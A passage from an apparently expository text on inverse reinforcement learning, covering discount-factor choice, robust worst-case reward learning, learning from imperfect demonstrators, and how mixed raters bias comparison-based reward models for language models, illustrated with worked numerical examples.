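If a slightly wrong γ can be so harmful, it seems strange to choose one deliberately. But Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that learning from an expert often works better with a discount factor below the true one, especially when there are few demonstrations. Their method infers a utility function using γ′, calculates the best policy for that function and γ′, and then asks how much worse this policy is than the expert's under the true utilities and the true γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most:

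(2M/(1 − γ′)²) × √(log(n × P/(2δ))/(2N)) + M × (γ − γ′)/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

Here M is the largest possible utility, n the number of states, N the number of observed actions, and P the number of policies that are best for some utility function at γ′. The part with the square root is the error from too little data, and it grows with γ′. The rest is the error from planning with too short a horizon, and it disappears when γ′ = γ.

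Consider an example with ten states, two actions, utilities between 0 and 1, a true γ of 0.9 and a δ of 0.05. P is 1,024, the number of ways to assign one action to each state. The loss can never exceed 10. After 1,000 observations, the limit is 8.8 with a γ′ of 0.8 and 15.2 with the true γ, which guarantees nothing because it is above 10. After 100,000 observations, the limit is 5.4 with 0.8 and 1.5 with the true γ. The shorter horizon, with a γ′ of 0.8, has the better guarantee below about 5,200 observations.

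Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit to overfitting. They argue that a longer horizon allows more policies, so the learner can fit more accidents in the data. This explanation works only if the utilities are restricted in some way. If every action in every state can have its own utility, then any policy is best for some utility function even when γ′ is 0, so P can't grow. The square-root term then rises with γ′ only because of the factor 1/(1 − γ′)². Xu and colleagues ran tests on four tasks, choosing the discount factor by cross-validation on held-out demonstrations, and the results supported their analysis.

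None of this contradicts Skalse and Abate, because Xu and colleagues judge the policy, not the utilities. They also use the inferred utilities with the discount factor that produced them, so the two errors can cancel. An observer who assumes that the collector's γ is 0.92 puts the value of a year with the painting at 5.32, more than twice the true value. But the purchase is then worth −100 + 5.32 + 0.92 × 104, or 1, the same as for the collector, so the observer still gives the right advice about buying. The observer would wrongly recommend borrowing the painting at any fee between 2.2 and 5.32. A horizon that is too short can therefore help a machine copy an expert in a familiar environment, but the utilities inferred with it are a poor guide to what the expert values or would do elsewhere.

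### Methods that assume less

Most algorithms pick one of the utility functions that fit, more or less arbitrarily, and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping all of them and choosing the action x whose worst case is least bad:

choose x to minimise the maximum of L(U, x) over all compatible U

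L(U, x) is the loss from choosing x if U is the true utility function.

Suppose an adviser has to recommend one plan to a naive gym-goer, who may be either of the two people described earlier. The two behave identically, but if future utility is not discounted, one should buy a membership and exercise, while the other should buy it and go home.

| Recommendation | Loss if exercise is good for them | Loss if exercise is bad for them | Worst case |
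|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and exercise | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Buy and go home | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Go home at once | 13 | 1 | 13 |

The robust choice is to stay at home, although it isn't the best plan for either person. The remaining worst-case loss is 13, and Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If the loss is too high, the adviser should collect other information, for example by asking how exercise feels, or accept a weaker guarantee.

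This protects the adviser against ambiguity but not against a wrong decision model, which can exclude the true utilities from the compatible set. One remedy is to replace the decision model with a limit on how badly the person chooses. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, they find every utility function under which the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best policy by at most a stated amount ε. They then keep only the functions that qualify for all demonstrators. The method applies whether a demonstrator falls short because of noise, bias or false beliefs.

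The observer still has to assume a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. The procrastinating smoker, who smokes every week, gets 2.73 less than the best policy would give, so a limit of 2 would rule out the smoker's true utilities. A limit of 3 would keep them, but it would also keep the reversed utilities, under which smoking every week is the best policy.

If the stated limits are correct, each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate utility functions. Kim and colleagues prove that the ideal policy is optimal or nearly optimal under the remaining functions if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost ideally. They also prove that no demonstrator has to be close to ideal, provided that for every seriously wrong utility function, at least one demonstrator's limit is tight enough to exclude it. A softmax method with a separate noise level for each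 demonstrator can keep a fixed error on data for which their method's error becomes arbitrarily small. Such softmax methods tend to assign high utility to whatever people do often, even when it is a common mistake.

The set may still be large. It can include a function that gives every action the same utility, which fits any behaviour but is no use for choosing a policy. Kim and colleagues therefore add further rules for picking one function from the set. In tests on a small grid and on fine-tuning a language model, their method did better than the alternatives tested.

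### Training AI systems on comparisons

Developers often train language models by showing people two answers, asking which is better and fitting a utility function to the replies. The usual model, which Lazzati and Metelli list as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is softmax choice with α = 1, so it treats every departure from the rater's true preference as random error. Kim and colleagues point out that the people who supply such data are imperfect and differ from one another. Suppose half the raters read carefully and choose an accurate answer over a longer, less accurate one 88 percent of the time, while the other half skim and choose the longer one 73 percent of the time. The log odds in favour of the accurate answer are 2 for the careful raters and −1 for the others, but a single model fitted to all the replies estimates them at 0.3. More replies from the same mix of raters would make this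 estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the value for either group.
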